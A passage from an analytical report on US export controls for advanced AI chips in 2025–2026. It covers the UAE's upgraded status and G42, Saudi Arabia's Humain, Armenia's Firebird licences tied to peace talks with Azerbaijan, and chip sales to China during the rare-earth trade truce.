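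The Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the decision. His *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) tied the chips to Emirati investment in American data centres, energy, chip factories and critical minerals. But deliveries were slow, and by July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size.

### War with Iran

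In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, in a campaign the American military named Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates and another in Bahrain. In April the Iranian armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people told Reuters that the map was accurate. The developers had not disclosed the location, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

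The attacks weakened one of the main arguments for building in the Gulf, which was speed. In a model by some contributors to Just Security's 2026 analysis, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the Emirates before the war and two years in the United States. The model then adds fairly cautious assumptions about the war's effects: a six-month construction delay, a 10 per cent rise in building costs (excluding computers) and an additional annual insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the capital invested. On those assumptions, a data centre in the Emirates was likely to earn less than one in the United States.

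The war also gave the Emirati government a new claim on American goodwill. Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had lobbied for chips for years. After the fighting began, they went directly to the White House, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting recounted by *The Jerusalem Post* in July 2026. They cited India, which had obtained better treatment under American export rules after becoming a "major defence partner" in 2016. The Biden administration had given the Emirates the same title in September 2024, but that alone did not change any export rule.

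### The rule of July 2026

BIS granted the request on 10 July 2026. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), cited the country's status as a defence partner and its support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury". The regulation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), credits the Emirates with "a key role" in that operation but does not describe the role. It also mentions the Emirates' own system for controlling sensitive trade and Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at over $1 trillion.

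BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and added it to A:5. The change affected much more than AI. It ended several restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes and made exports to the country eligible for a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). Under STA, exporters can send certain military items, satellites and equipment for oil, desalination and nuclear power to trusted buyers without individual licences if they meet certification and record-keeping conditions.

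BIS was more careful with chips. The move from D:4 to A:5 would on its own have freed almost every buyer in the Emirates from chip licensing. BIS therefore kept the licence requirement for the Emirates by name and exempted only buyers on a published list. It also limited STA to listed buyers, although companies in other A:5 countries can use it without individual approval.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods under STA |
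|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| MGX | Licence required, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications | No |
| All other companies | Licence required | No |

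The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or contractors. Any other company can ask to join the list, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Nobody on the list may pass the chips on to an unlisted end user without a licence, and BIS's general bans on exports for certain uses and to certain users still apply.

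Il Foglio noted that the exemption has no publicly stated limit on quantity. For G42, this was the largest change. Until July, it had permission for 35,000 chips on terms that BIS would monitor. Afterwards, it could order as many as Nvidia would sell it, and the regulation imposed no security standards, audits or reporting duties on its purchases. In practice, the limit is the supply of electricity and buildings. By Soliman's ratio, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE can power about 100,000 chips.

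The rule exempted G42 and the Emirati government from licensing, but unlisted Emirati companies still needed a licence. The exemption covers only chips sent to the Emirates or moved within it, so it does not help G42 equip a data centre in another country. Just Security therefore overstated the change when it wrote that the Commerce Department had "lifted restrictions" on chip exports to the Emirates and that G42 could now build huge data centres at home and abroad. A law firm note, Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), more accurately states that the rule "does not generally ease exports" of AI chips.

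Morgan Lewis also identifies a possible benefit for Emirati investors. Foreigners who buy into certain American technology companies must notify CFIUS, the government committee that screens foreign investment. They can sometimes skip the notification if they would be eligible to receive the company's technology under STA. The Emirati government may now qualify, but G42 does not, because BIS left it out of STA.

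### The plan to make G42 American

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS decides otherwise. According to the regulation's preamble, the two companies will have to apply for approval to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date.

The BIS rule does not define "US company", as Morgan Lewis notes. Becoming one could mean registering in an American state, moving the headquarters or selling a majority of the shares to Americans. These steps would have very different effects, because a company can register in Delaware in a day without changing who controls it. People familiar with the discussions told the *Wall Street Journal* that G42 planned to become a US company with mainly American shareholders.

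A real transfer of ownership would be a substantial concession. Just Security's 2026 analysis, which otherwise argues against the upgrade, accepts that the transfer would give the US government more oversight of G42's operations. Sheikh Tahnoon would also give up majority ownership of the company at the centre of the Emirates' AI plans.

The deadline gives Washington some leverage, though less than it had before. If G42 does not become American, it can still apply under the ordinary procedure and might have an answer within 30 days. If BIS rejected the application, G42 would keep the chips it had already bought. A company that expects stricter treatment after April 2027 therefore has good reason to order as many chips as it can house before then.

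### A dispersed and fortified campus

Better access to chips did not make the campus safer. Iran struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July 2026, after a ceasefire collapsed. In September Reuters, citing six sources, reported that the Emirates was quietly revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt project and would probably build a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site in Abu Dhabi.

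Two of Reuters' sources said the first gigawatt would go ahead at its existing site, with changes to protect it from air attack. For later phases, officials were considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside the mountains of the north and northeast. The designers were also adding missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems. Reuters could not establish how much this would cost or how long it would take.

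G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuing to review the details to meet the security standards for infrastructure of this size. OpenAI said it was making good progress. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026. It also reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, saw AI services as a possible export industry for the country.

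American companies have kept working with Abu Dhabi despite the attacks. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services in November 2026. Funds from the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Emirati money therefore matters to the same American companies that benefit from easier chip exports to the Emirates.

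Spreading the campus across several smaller sites will make it harder to destroy from the air, but each site will need its own guards, network defences and inspections. If American officials want to check that the chips have stayed where they should be, they will have more places to visit.

### The case for the upgrade

Supporters see the Emirates as a partner that has sided with the United States. "The UAE is all in on American tech. We are not hedging," Al Otaiba says in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy also cites the country's record with other sensitive technology. An Emirati state investor has backed the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries for more than 15 years, and the Emirates runs a civilian nuclear programme under a 2009 agreement with the United States. BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates and works with the local authorities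 to stop diversion.

Soliman argues on economic grounds that whichever country controls the most computing power will lead in AI, and that the United States must therefore add capacity abroad as well as at home. The Gulf offers cheap energy and governments that can build quickly. American cloud companies could use data centres there to serve customers in Asia and Africa, who might otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers.

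The risk that China would supply the Emirates if the United States did not was smaller than the administration suggested when it made the 2025 deal. Just Security collected estimates that China's leading chip manufacturer would produce about 400,000 of Huawei's AI chips that year, fewer than Chinese customers wanted, and each was less powerful than Nvidia's best. China could not have supplied the Emirates with 500,000 advanced chips a year, so the United States was in a strong position to insist on its terms.

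The argument from loyalty has better evidence. The Emirates sided with the United States in the war, and Iranian missiles struck data centres on its territory. Governments reward allies partly to show other countries that they reward support. But a reward for past support differs from a bargain, because the recipient has already given its support. In July, neither government announced any new Emirati commitment on security, China or Russia. BIS said only that the Emirates had "reaffirmed" its 2025 investment promises.

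### The case against it

Just Security's 2026 analysis objects mainly to this imbalance. It argues that control over computing power may be one of the most valuable geopolitical assets the United States will have in the coming years, and that the administration gave much of it away while asking for little. The sequence of deals supports this criticism. G42 made its clearest concession, breaking with Huawei, in 2024, when it could not get American chips for itself. By 2026 it could get them, and the only new commitment reported was a plan for G42 to become an American company.

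The loss of oversight may be more serious, because BIS no longer reviews an application or sets conditions for each shipment to a listed buyer. Just Security argued that licence conditions had been the legal basis for keeping Chinese companies from renting Emirati computing power remotely, so the exemption removed that limit for listed buyers. BIS dealt with at least part of this problem in November 2026 by introducing a worldwide licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

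G42 may also host frontier models whose weights thieves could copy, and American officials now have fewer powers to demand that it protect them. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the *Wall Street Journal* that being a good partner over Iran did not show that the Emirates could keep a data centre secure. The administration's reasons for the upgrade do mix the two questions, although military support is evidence of political loyalty and reveals very little about network security.

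Emirati companies reject this criticism. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs 2026), Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, said that the upgrade would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate. G42 can also point to its compliance systems, including the "Assurance Compute Framework" it announced in February 2026 as part of Pax Silica, a State Department programme to secure the AI supply chain. The Senate Democrats reply that the company is helping to write standards that will govern its own purchases. Morgan Lewis expects the systems that Emirati companies built for their earlier licences to shape what Washington asks of others in the region. That would preserve some of the old conditions informally, but BIS could not enforce them as it can the terms of a licence.

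The upgrade will also make other governments harder to refuse. Just Security expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for the same treatment, and Morgan Lewis advises its clients to treat the Emirati rule as the likely template. If several succeed, American officials will give up shipment-by-shipment control over a much larger share of the world's chips.

### Sheikh Tahnoon and World Liberty Financial

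The most politically damaging objection concerns reported payments to the Trump and Witkoff families. Donald Trump, Steve Witkoff and their sons launched a cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, in September 2024. Witkoff later became Trump's Middle East envoy. The Senate Democrats' report, which relies largely on newspaper investigations, says that entities linked to Sheikh Tahnoon secretly bought 49 per cent of the company for $500 million four days before Trump took office in January 2025. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million of that up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

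Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, also joined World Liberty's board. In May 2025, the month of the AI framework, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A company that issues such a currency can earn interest on the money behind it. The report quotes a Bloomberg estimate that a yield of 4 per cent would generate $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

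The Democrats list ten decisions between March 2025 and February 2026 that they believe benefited the Emirates, including the 2025 chip framework and G42's licence, and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman from California, used similar words about the July 2026 rule. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

The timing and size of these transactions justify an investigation, but they do not prove that anyone traded chips for money. Several decisions on the list have other plausible explanations. The end of the Diffusion Rule, for example, helped about 120 countries and pleased American chipmakers. The Biden administration had already begun to draw the Emirates closer in 2024, and the war gave Washington a public reason for the final step. The Commerce Department also delayed G42's chips for months after the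 framework and then approved far fewer than the company wanted, which would be surprising if the investment had simply bought the policy.

The suspicion is hard to settle because the government has not published the conditions of the 2025 licence or explained what G42 must do to count as American. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the government treated G42 as it would any other buyer. The doubt also weakens the agreement. Just Security expects political scrutiny to continue and thinks a change of leadership in Washington could put the upgrade at risk.

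## Saudi Arabia and Armenia: chips within wider political deals

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, the same limit as G42. The next day Firebird, a San Francisco start-up, announced that it had an export licence for a data centre in Armenia. In both countries the chips were part of wider negotiations. Saudi Arabia and the United States were also discussing fighter jets, nuclear power and nearly a trillion dollars of investment, and Armenia was trying to end decades of conflict with Azerbaijan.

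### Humain's orders and its licence

When Trump visited Riyadh in May 2025, Nvidia agreed to ship 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. During the same visit, Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). But Saudi buyers had needed licences for such chips since 2023, and Washington approved exports to the Emirates first. Middle East Eye's *US approves AI chip exports to UAE* attributes the delays to security concerns and says the Saudi talks were still in progress at the time.

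On the day it received the licence, Humain announced that it planned to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia products over three years, according to The Daily Tribune's *Saudi AI firm Humain inks Nvidia deal as US allows chip sales*. The licence covered about 6 per cent of that number, although some of the 600,000 were for data centres in the United States and needed no export licence. Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* includes a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia, a 100-megawatt data centre with AMD and Cisco that could grow to 1 gigawatt, and a 2-gigawatt cluster with the American start-up Luma AI. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) uses a ratio of 500,000 chips per gigawatt. At that ratio, the Nvidia project alone would need 250,000 chips, about seven times what the licence allowed.

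Deliveries are harder to trace. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services were reportedly using them by the following summer, according to Just Security. The company later told a Saudi technology conference that its AI infrastructure was operational, which could mean that it was running a few thousand chips or all 35,000. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, welcomed the announcement because most of the ventures unveiled with it involved American firms.

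Licensing may not have been Humain's only difficulty. On a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026, its executives gave so few specifics about their building plans that some listeners mocked them online. Just Security also reports signs of weaker demand for the best chips in the region, and notes that Saudi officials had begun to emphasise using AI over training new models even before the war with Iran. In August, Humain and AMD launched a small ready-made system for companies that want AI without a giant data centre, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch 'AI in a Box' to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). The system is a sensible product for a bank or an oil company, but it is far from what frontier AI development requires.

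### Jets, reactors and an AI partnership

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman met Trump in Washington on 18 November 2025, the day before the chip approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists what they agreed:

- Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.
- The two leaders signed a defence agreement, and Saudi Arabia agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks.
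- Trump approved future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets.
- The governments declared that they had finished negotiating on civil nuclear energy, and they signed a framework on critical minerals.
- They signed a memorandum on AI.

The jets were probably a bigger concession than the chips. Saudi Arabia had asked for 48 F-35s, and Israel was the only country in the Middle East that had any (Biswas and Bhandari, 2025). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the sale still needed approval from Congress, and the nuclear talks had not produced a formal commitment on non-proliferation.

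The AI memorandum was to give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while "protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". The White House told the reporter Alexandra Kelley that it had no further details. On 19 November the two foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Their joint statement, *The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2025), adds little detail. It covers the supply of advanced chips, AI applications, infrastructure, training and investment, and it praises the kingdom's land, energy and location. It gives no quantities or security terms and does not mention China.

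This silence matters because Saudi Arabia had Chinese ties of its own. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, written after the May visit, reports that the venture capital arm of Aramco, the state oil company, joined a $400 million investment round in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024. Huawei's cloud business was helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh. The article proposes that Washington make chips conditional on limits to such investments and on replacing Chinese cloud services in sensitive areas, but it considers complete separation unrealistic.

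Neither the White House's account nor the joint statement contains a Saudi promise on either point. Bloomberg's sources did say that the wider agreements barred passing technology to hostile states, and the unpublished conditions of Humain's licence may go further. G42, by contrast, had publicly promised to drop Huawei before Microsoft invested in it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export rules (Fortune, 2025). That warning applied to every buyer, including those in Saudi Arabia, without any concession from Riyadh.

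### Riyadh after the Emirati upgrade

In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates to group A:5, eight months after the Emirates had received a licence identical to Saudi Arabia's. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other state in the Middle East, Israel included, had the new status. Saudi buyers still needed American permission for advanced chips.

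Just Security expected Riyadh to ask for the same treatment as the Emirates and doubted that Washington could keep favouring one Gulf monarchy over another. It reported no formal Saudi request and no approval for Humain beyond the 35,000 chips. The Washington Institute recommends closer cooperation with the kingdom on AI, with conditions tied to the broader strategic partnership. Those conditions would be easier to negotiate while the kingdom still needs licences than after an upgrade like the Emirati one.

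### How a data centre entered the Armenian peace talks

Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for decades over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan with a mostly Armenian population. Azerbaijan seized all of it in 2023, and about 100,000 ethnic Armenians fled. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, then had to persuade voters to accept peace with the country that had defeated them.

In 2024, a state university project in Armenia obtained licences for 64 Nvidia H100 chips only after more than six months of talks with the Biden administration, according to a former member of parliament cited in PAN.am's *Armenia moves toward major U.S. AI infrastructure hub* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Those chips made up the largest supercomputer in the region at the time.

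Firebird, whose founders are of Armenian origin, had much larger plans. Nvidia announced its Armenian project in June 2025, and Firebird applied for a licence for about 6,000 chips. In the same month, Steve Witkoff's team drew up a document on the peace process that proposed closer economic ties with Armenia, support for its technology sector and export licences for Firebird. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the document in September 2026, and Armenpress' *Pashinyan has clear public mandate to establish peace with Azerbaijan* summarises the findings. *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal* (Ostiller, 2026) reports that the American ambassador, Kristina Kvien, also met Commerce Department officials to ask whether they could authorise the sale.

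According to JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips*, the reasoning was that Pashinyan needed visible economic gains to offset the political cost of an agreement. On 8 August 2025, he and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, met Trump in Washington. Their governments initialled a peace treaty, settling its wording but not bringing it into force.

The United States and Armenia also signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors that day. Its text, published in Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S*, contains no promise to supply chips and does not mention Firebird, the treaty or any number of chips. The two governments agreed to strengthen Armenia's export controls, prevent the diversion of AI resources and work towards a better status for Armenia under American export rules. The memorandum lasts a year at a time and creates no legal rights or obligations.

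### What Firebird may import and what it has built

Three months after the summit, Firebird still had no licence. Pashinyan said he had raised the matter with Trump because investors were worried, according to Armenpress' *Armenian Prime Minister thanks Trump for greenlighting Nvidia exports for major project*. Approval came in November. Firebird (2025) announced a first investment of $500 million and promised to start operating in the first half of 2026.

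Vice President JD Vance announced approval of a second, far larger licence in Yerevan, the Armenian capital, in February 2026. It covers another 41,000 GB300s, as part of a $4 billion expansion described in Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*. Armenia, a country of about three million people, received permission for more chips than either Humain or G42 had in November. Counting each GB300 as one processor, the 41,000 have about three times the total processing performance that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Armenia over three years.

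Firebird opened its first site in Hrazdan, Armenia, in August 2026, about a month late. The site has 6,144 of Nvidia's B200 chips and 15 megawatts of power, according to The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region's biggest AI factory* (2026); JAMnews gives the Armenian government's figure of 18 megawatts. NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* reports that Firebird plans more than 70,000 chips and 300 megawatts in the country by the end of 2027. The two known licences cover about 47,000 chips, so the plan needs at least one more approval.

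| | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Firebird, Armenia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Up to 600,000 Nvidia products over three years, some in the United States | More than 70,000 chips by the end of 2027 |
| Known licences | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | About 6,000 chips, then 41,000 GB300s |
| Known deliveries | Some Blackwell chips, number unpublished | 6,144 B200s |

The US government also has more control over Firebird, an American company it can give orders to directly, than over Humain, which answers to the Saudi state. Bloomberg reported that a fifth of the Armenian capacity would serve local researchers, start-ups and government, with the rest going to foreign companies. The first named customer is Perplexity, an American AI search company. The Next Web questions whether enough other customers will send their work to the Caucasus to use 300 megawatts of capacity.

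### Whether the chips changed the outcome

The evidence that chips were part of a bargain is stronger for Armenia. People involved in the talks told both *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg that American negotiators had offered chips as an inducement, and the Witkoff document shows that the idea predated the summit. The size of the second licence is also consistent with this account. Steve Daines, a Republican senator who has visited the region several times, called getting the chips "a crucial political win" for Pashinyan.

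Armenia might have made peace without the chips. Pashinyan's spokesperson described the technology agreement as one of several "peace dividends", which could mean a benefit of peace rather than a reason for it. Armenia had lost Nagorno-Karabakh, and Russia, its traditional protector, was occupied with its war in Ukraine. The Bulwark's *Who Deserves Credit for the Armenia–Azerbaijan Peace Deal?* argues that the United States had "remarkably little influence, but a great deal of luck". Armenia's military defeat is a more convincing explanation of why Pashinyan wanted a peace agreement, though the chips probably made it easier for him to defend at home.

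By rewarding Armenia with chips rather than weapons, Washington could strengthen Pashinyan politically without giving Azerbaijan much cause for alarm. Zaur Shiriyev, a Carnegie scholar, told Eurasianet that advanced chips "do not turn into weapons on their own", in comments carried by The Armenian Mirror-Spectator (2025). Azerbaijan's military lead rested on years of spending on drones and precision weapons, and a data centre would not soon change that.

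Nobody can sensibly say how much of the Saudi result was due to chips. Saudi Arabia first pledged $600 billion six months before Humain had a licence, and added almost $400 billion in the same week that it obtained the licence, the jets and the defence agreement. It had signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan that September, so it was clearly concerned about its security. The total pledge is also a doubtful measure of what Washington gained, because it is close to the kingdom's annual economic output and the White House gave no timetable for it.

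### When the chips came late

Both agreements survived the delays. Riyadh waited six months for Humain's licence and raised its investment pledge the day before the Commerce Department announced the approval. Armenia and Azerbaijan opened trade with each other while Firebird was still building its data centre, and in January 2026 Armenia and the United States adopted a framework for the Trump Route, a planned transport link across Armenia between Azerbaijan and its exclave of Nakhchivan. But Ostiller notes that the peace treaty was still unsigned in September 2026, a year after the summit. Washington had by then approved about 47,000 chips for Armenia. It can still refuse the remaining chips or a better export status, but it has already given Pashinyan the data centre he wanted to show voters.

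It is unclear whether Armenia would lose the licences if the peace failed. The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* points out that nobody has published the licences' terms, and that the Commerce Department has not said whether an export licence can depend on a diplomatic outcome.

Azerbaijan has waited longer for some of its rewards. Trump suspended a legal restriction on American aid to the country on the day of the summit, and Armenia joined Azerbaijan in asking to close an international mediation process that Azerbaijan had long wanted to end. Both were gains, but the road to Nakhchivan had not opened by the end of August 2026. A charter that Vance signed in the Azerbaijani capital, Baku, in February mentions AI data centres without naming a company, a number of chips or a date, according to JAMnews. Hikmet Hajiyev, an aide to Aliyev, told *The Wall Street Journal*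 that his country had wanted peace anyway: "We won the war and also wanted to achieve peace." Kazakhstan, which was not a party to the conflict, has moved faster and signed a $10 billion data centre agreement with Firebird in June 2026.

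## China: chip sales in the trade truce

From 2022, BIS refused by default to license exports of advanced AI chips to China, and no Chinese concession would have changed that. In 2025 the Trump administration began to bargain over these exports. It blocked sales of one Nvidia chip in April, allowed them again in July during talks on rare earths, and in December agreed to allow sales of another chip that was nearly seven times as powerful. During 2026 Beijing itself kept most of the more powerful chips out of mainland China.

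### The H20, blocked and released

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the limits of October 2023. Its peak rate without sparsity is 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP

For a chip of the H20's density, BIS would have required advance notice of sales to China starting at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400. Nvidia had reduced the chip's processing power but not its memory, which the H20 reads at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed matters most for running a trained model, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights as it produces an answer. TPP does not count memory, so the H20 was weak by the official measure but still very useful to a company with many AI customers.

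On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplies it could no longer use. On 4 April, in response to Trump's new tariffs, China had begun requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets made with them.

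Negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June, where China agreed to speed up its magnet licences. In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to license the H20 after all. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the United States had used the chip as a "negotiating chip" in both cities, and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, also tied its release to the magnets. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for the licences, so the magnets may not have been the only reason. Still, two cabinet members had described a security control as something to trade, and the H20 was as suitable for a supercomputer in July as it had been in April.

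In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The payment also did nothing to reduce the risk that BIS had cited in April, that the chips could be used in Chinese supercomputers.

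The 15 per cent share turned out to be worth very little. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing proposals in Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that any existed. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told the largest ones to stop ordering another chip that Nvidia had made for China. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, and 15 per cent of that is about $7.5 million. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition for the lack of large orders.

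### China's own export licences

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of the strongest magnets, which are used in car motors, missiles and factory robots. To export a controlled metal, a Chinese company must apply to the Ministry of Commerce, naming the foreign customer and explaining how the customer will use it. The ministry has 45 working days to decide. It can put pressure on a country by answering slowly, without announcing a ban, and it learns from the applications which foreign factories depend on which materials. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint and panopticon effects both apply, this time in China's favour.

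In May 2025, only about six weeks after the licensing began, Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run short of magnets. American companies could eventually replace Chinese magnets, but new mines and refineries take years to build. China is in much the same position with advanced chips.

Beijing has separate rules for other minerals. In December 2024, a day after BIS issued new chip controls, the Ministry of Commerce published Announcement No. 46. The first clause bans exports of dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to American military users. Under the second, the ministry would in principle refuse sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States, and would examine graphite sales more closely. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium, and China produces nearly all the world's gallium. The second clause has been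 suspended since November 2025, but the ban on military buyers remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

On 9 October 2025 China went much further, adding five more rare earths to its list and claiming authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The ministry would decide case by case on materials for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. The controls worked much like the American foreign direct product rule and could have reached TSMC's factories in Taiwan, as that rule does.

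### The Busan truce and the subsidiaries rule

China's October controls followed an American escalation. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its blacklists to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. Until then, a blacklisted company could often keep buying American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The new rule closed that gap for thousands of companies, and exporters had to work out who owned their customers.

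Trump responded to the rare-earth controls by threatening additional tariffs of 100 per cent. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a one-year truce. China suspended its October controls and promised to buy American soybeans. The United States cut some tariffs and suspended the subsidiaries rule until November 2026.

BIS already required licences to sell AI chips to any company headquartered in China, so the suspension mattered more for other American goods, including some of the equipment and parts that Chinese chipmakers need. BIS had presented the suspended rule as a way to stop evasion of its blacklists, and the evasion could now resume. Beijing had learned that a threat to rare-earth supplies could get an American export control lifted within weeks. In exchange, China suspended its October controls and, in November, its 2024 ban on gallium, germanium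 and antimony, but it kept the licensing system of April 2025.

### The H200 and the 25 per cent tariff

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the sales revenue. He excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The H200 combines the H100's processor with larger and faster memory, so it has the same total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, about 6.7 times the H20's.

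In January 2026, BIS put the decision into its rules by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. Exporters had to show that the sales would not cause shortages for American buyers, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and vet their Chinese customers. For each chip model, China could receive at most half as much total computing power as American customers had bought.

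The US government collected its share through an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia routed chips for China through the United States, where they incurred a 25 per cent tariff. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) calls this a loophole in the chip ban that "infuriated China hawks". The route also allowed the chips to be tested in the United States.

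The allowances were generous for an embargoed country. Washington cleared ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, another internet company, to buy up to 100,000 H200s each:

100,000 × 15,832 = 1,583,200,000 TPP

That is twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an entire middle-tier country over three years. It is about three-quarters of G42's November 2025 licence if one counts the Emirati company's chips in their fastest format, and slightly more than that licence if one compares performance on 8-bit calculations. G42, a partner that had promised to drop Huawei and invest heavily in the United States, thus received a licence roughly the same size as that of a single Chinese internet company.

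Washington gained nothing obvious in return. Trump announced the decision after the truce was in place, and China made no new public commitment. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the change to months of lobbying by Huang.

### How many chips arrived

In July 2026, seven months after the announcement, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

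By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the United States had allowed them to buy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays *Financial Times* reporting, says Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips. Regulators told the companies they could ship those H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system, but Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

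In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 420 megawatts, excluding cooling. By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and Washington had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba.

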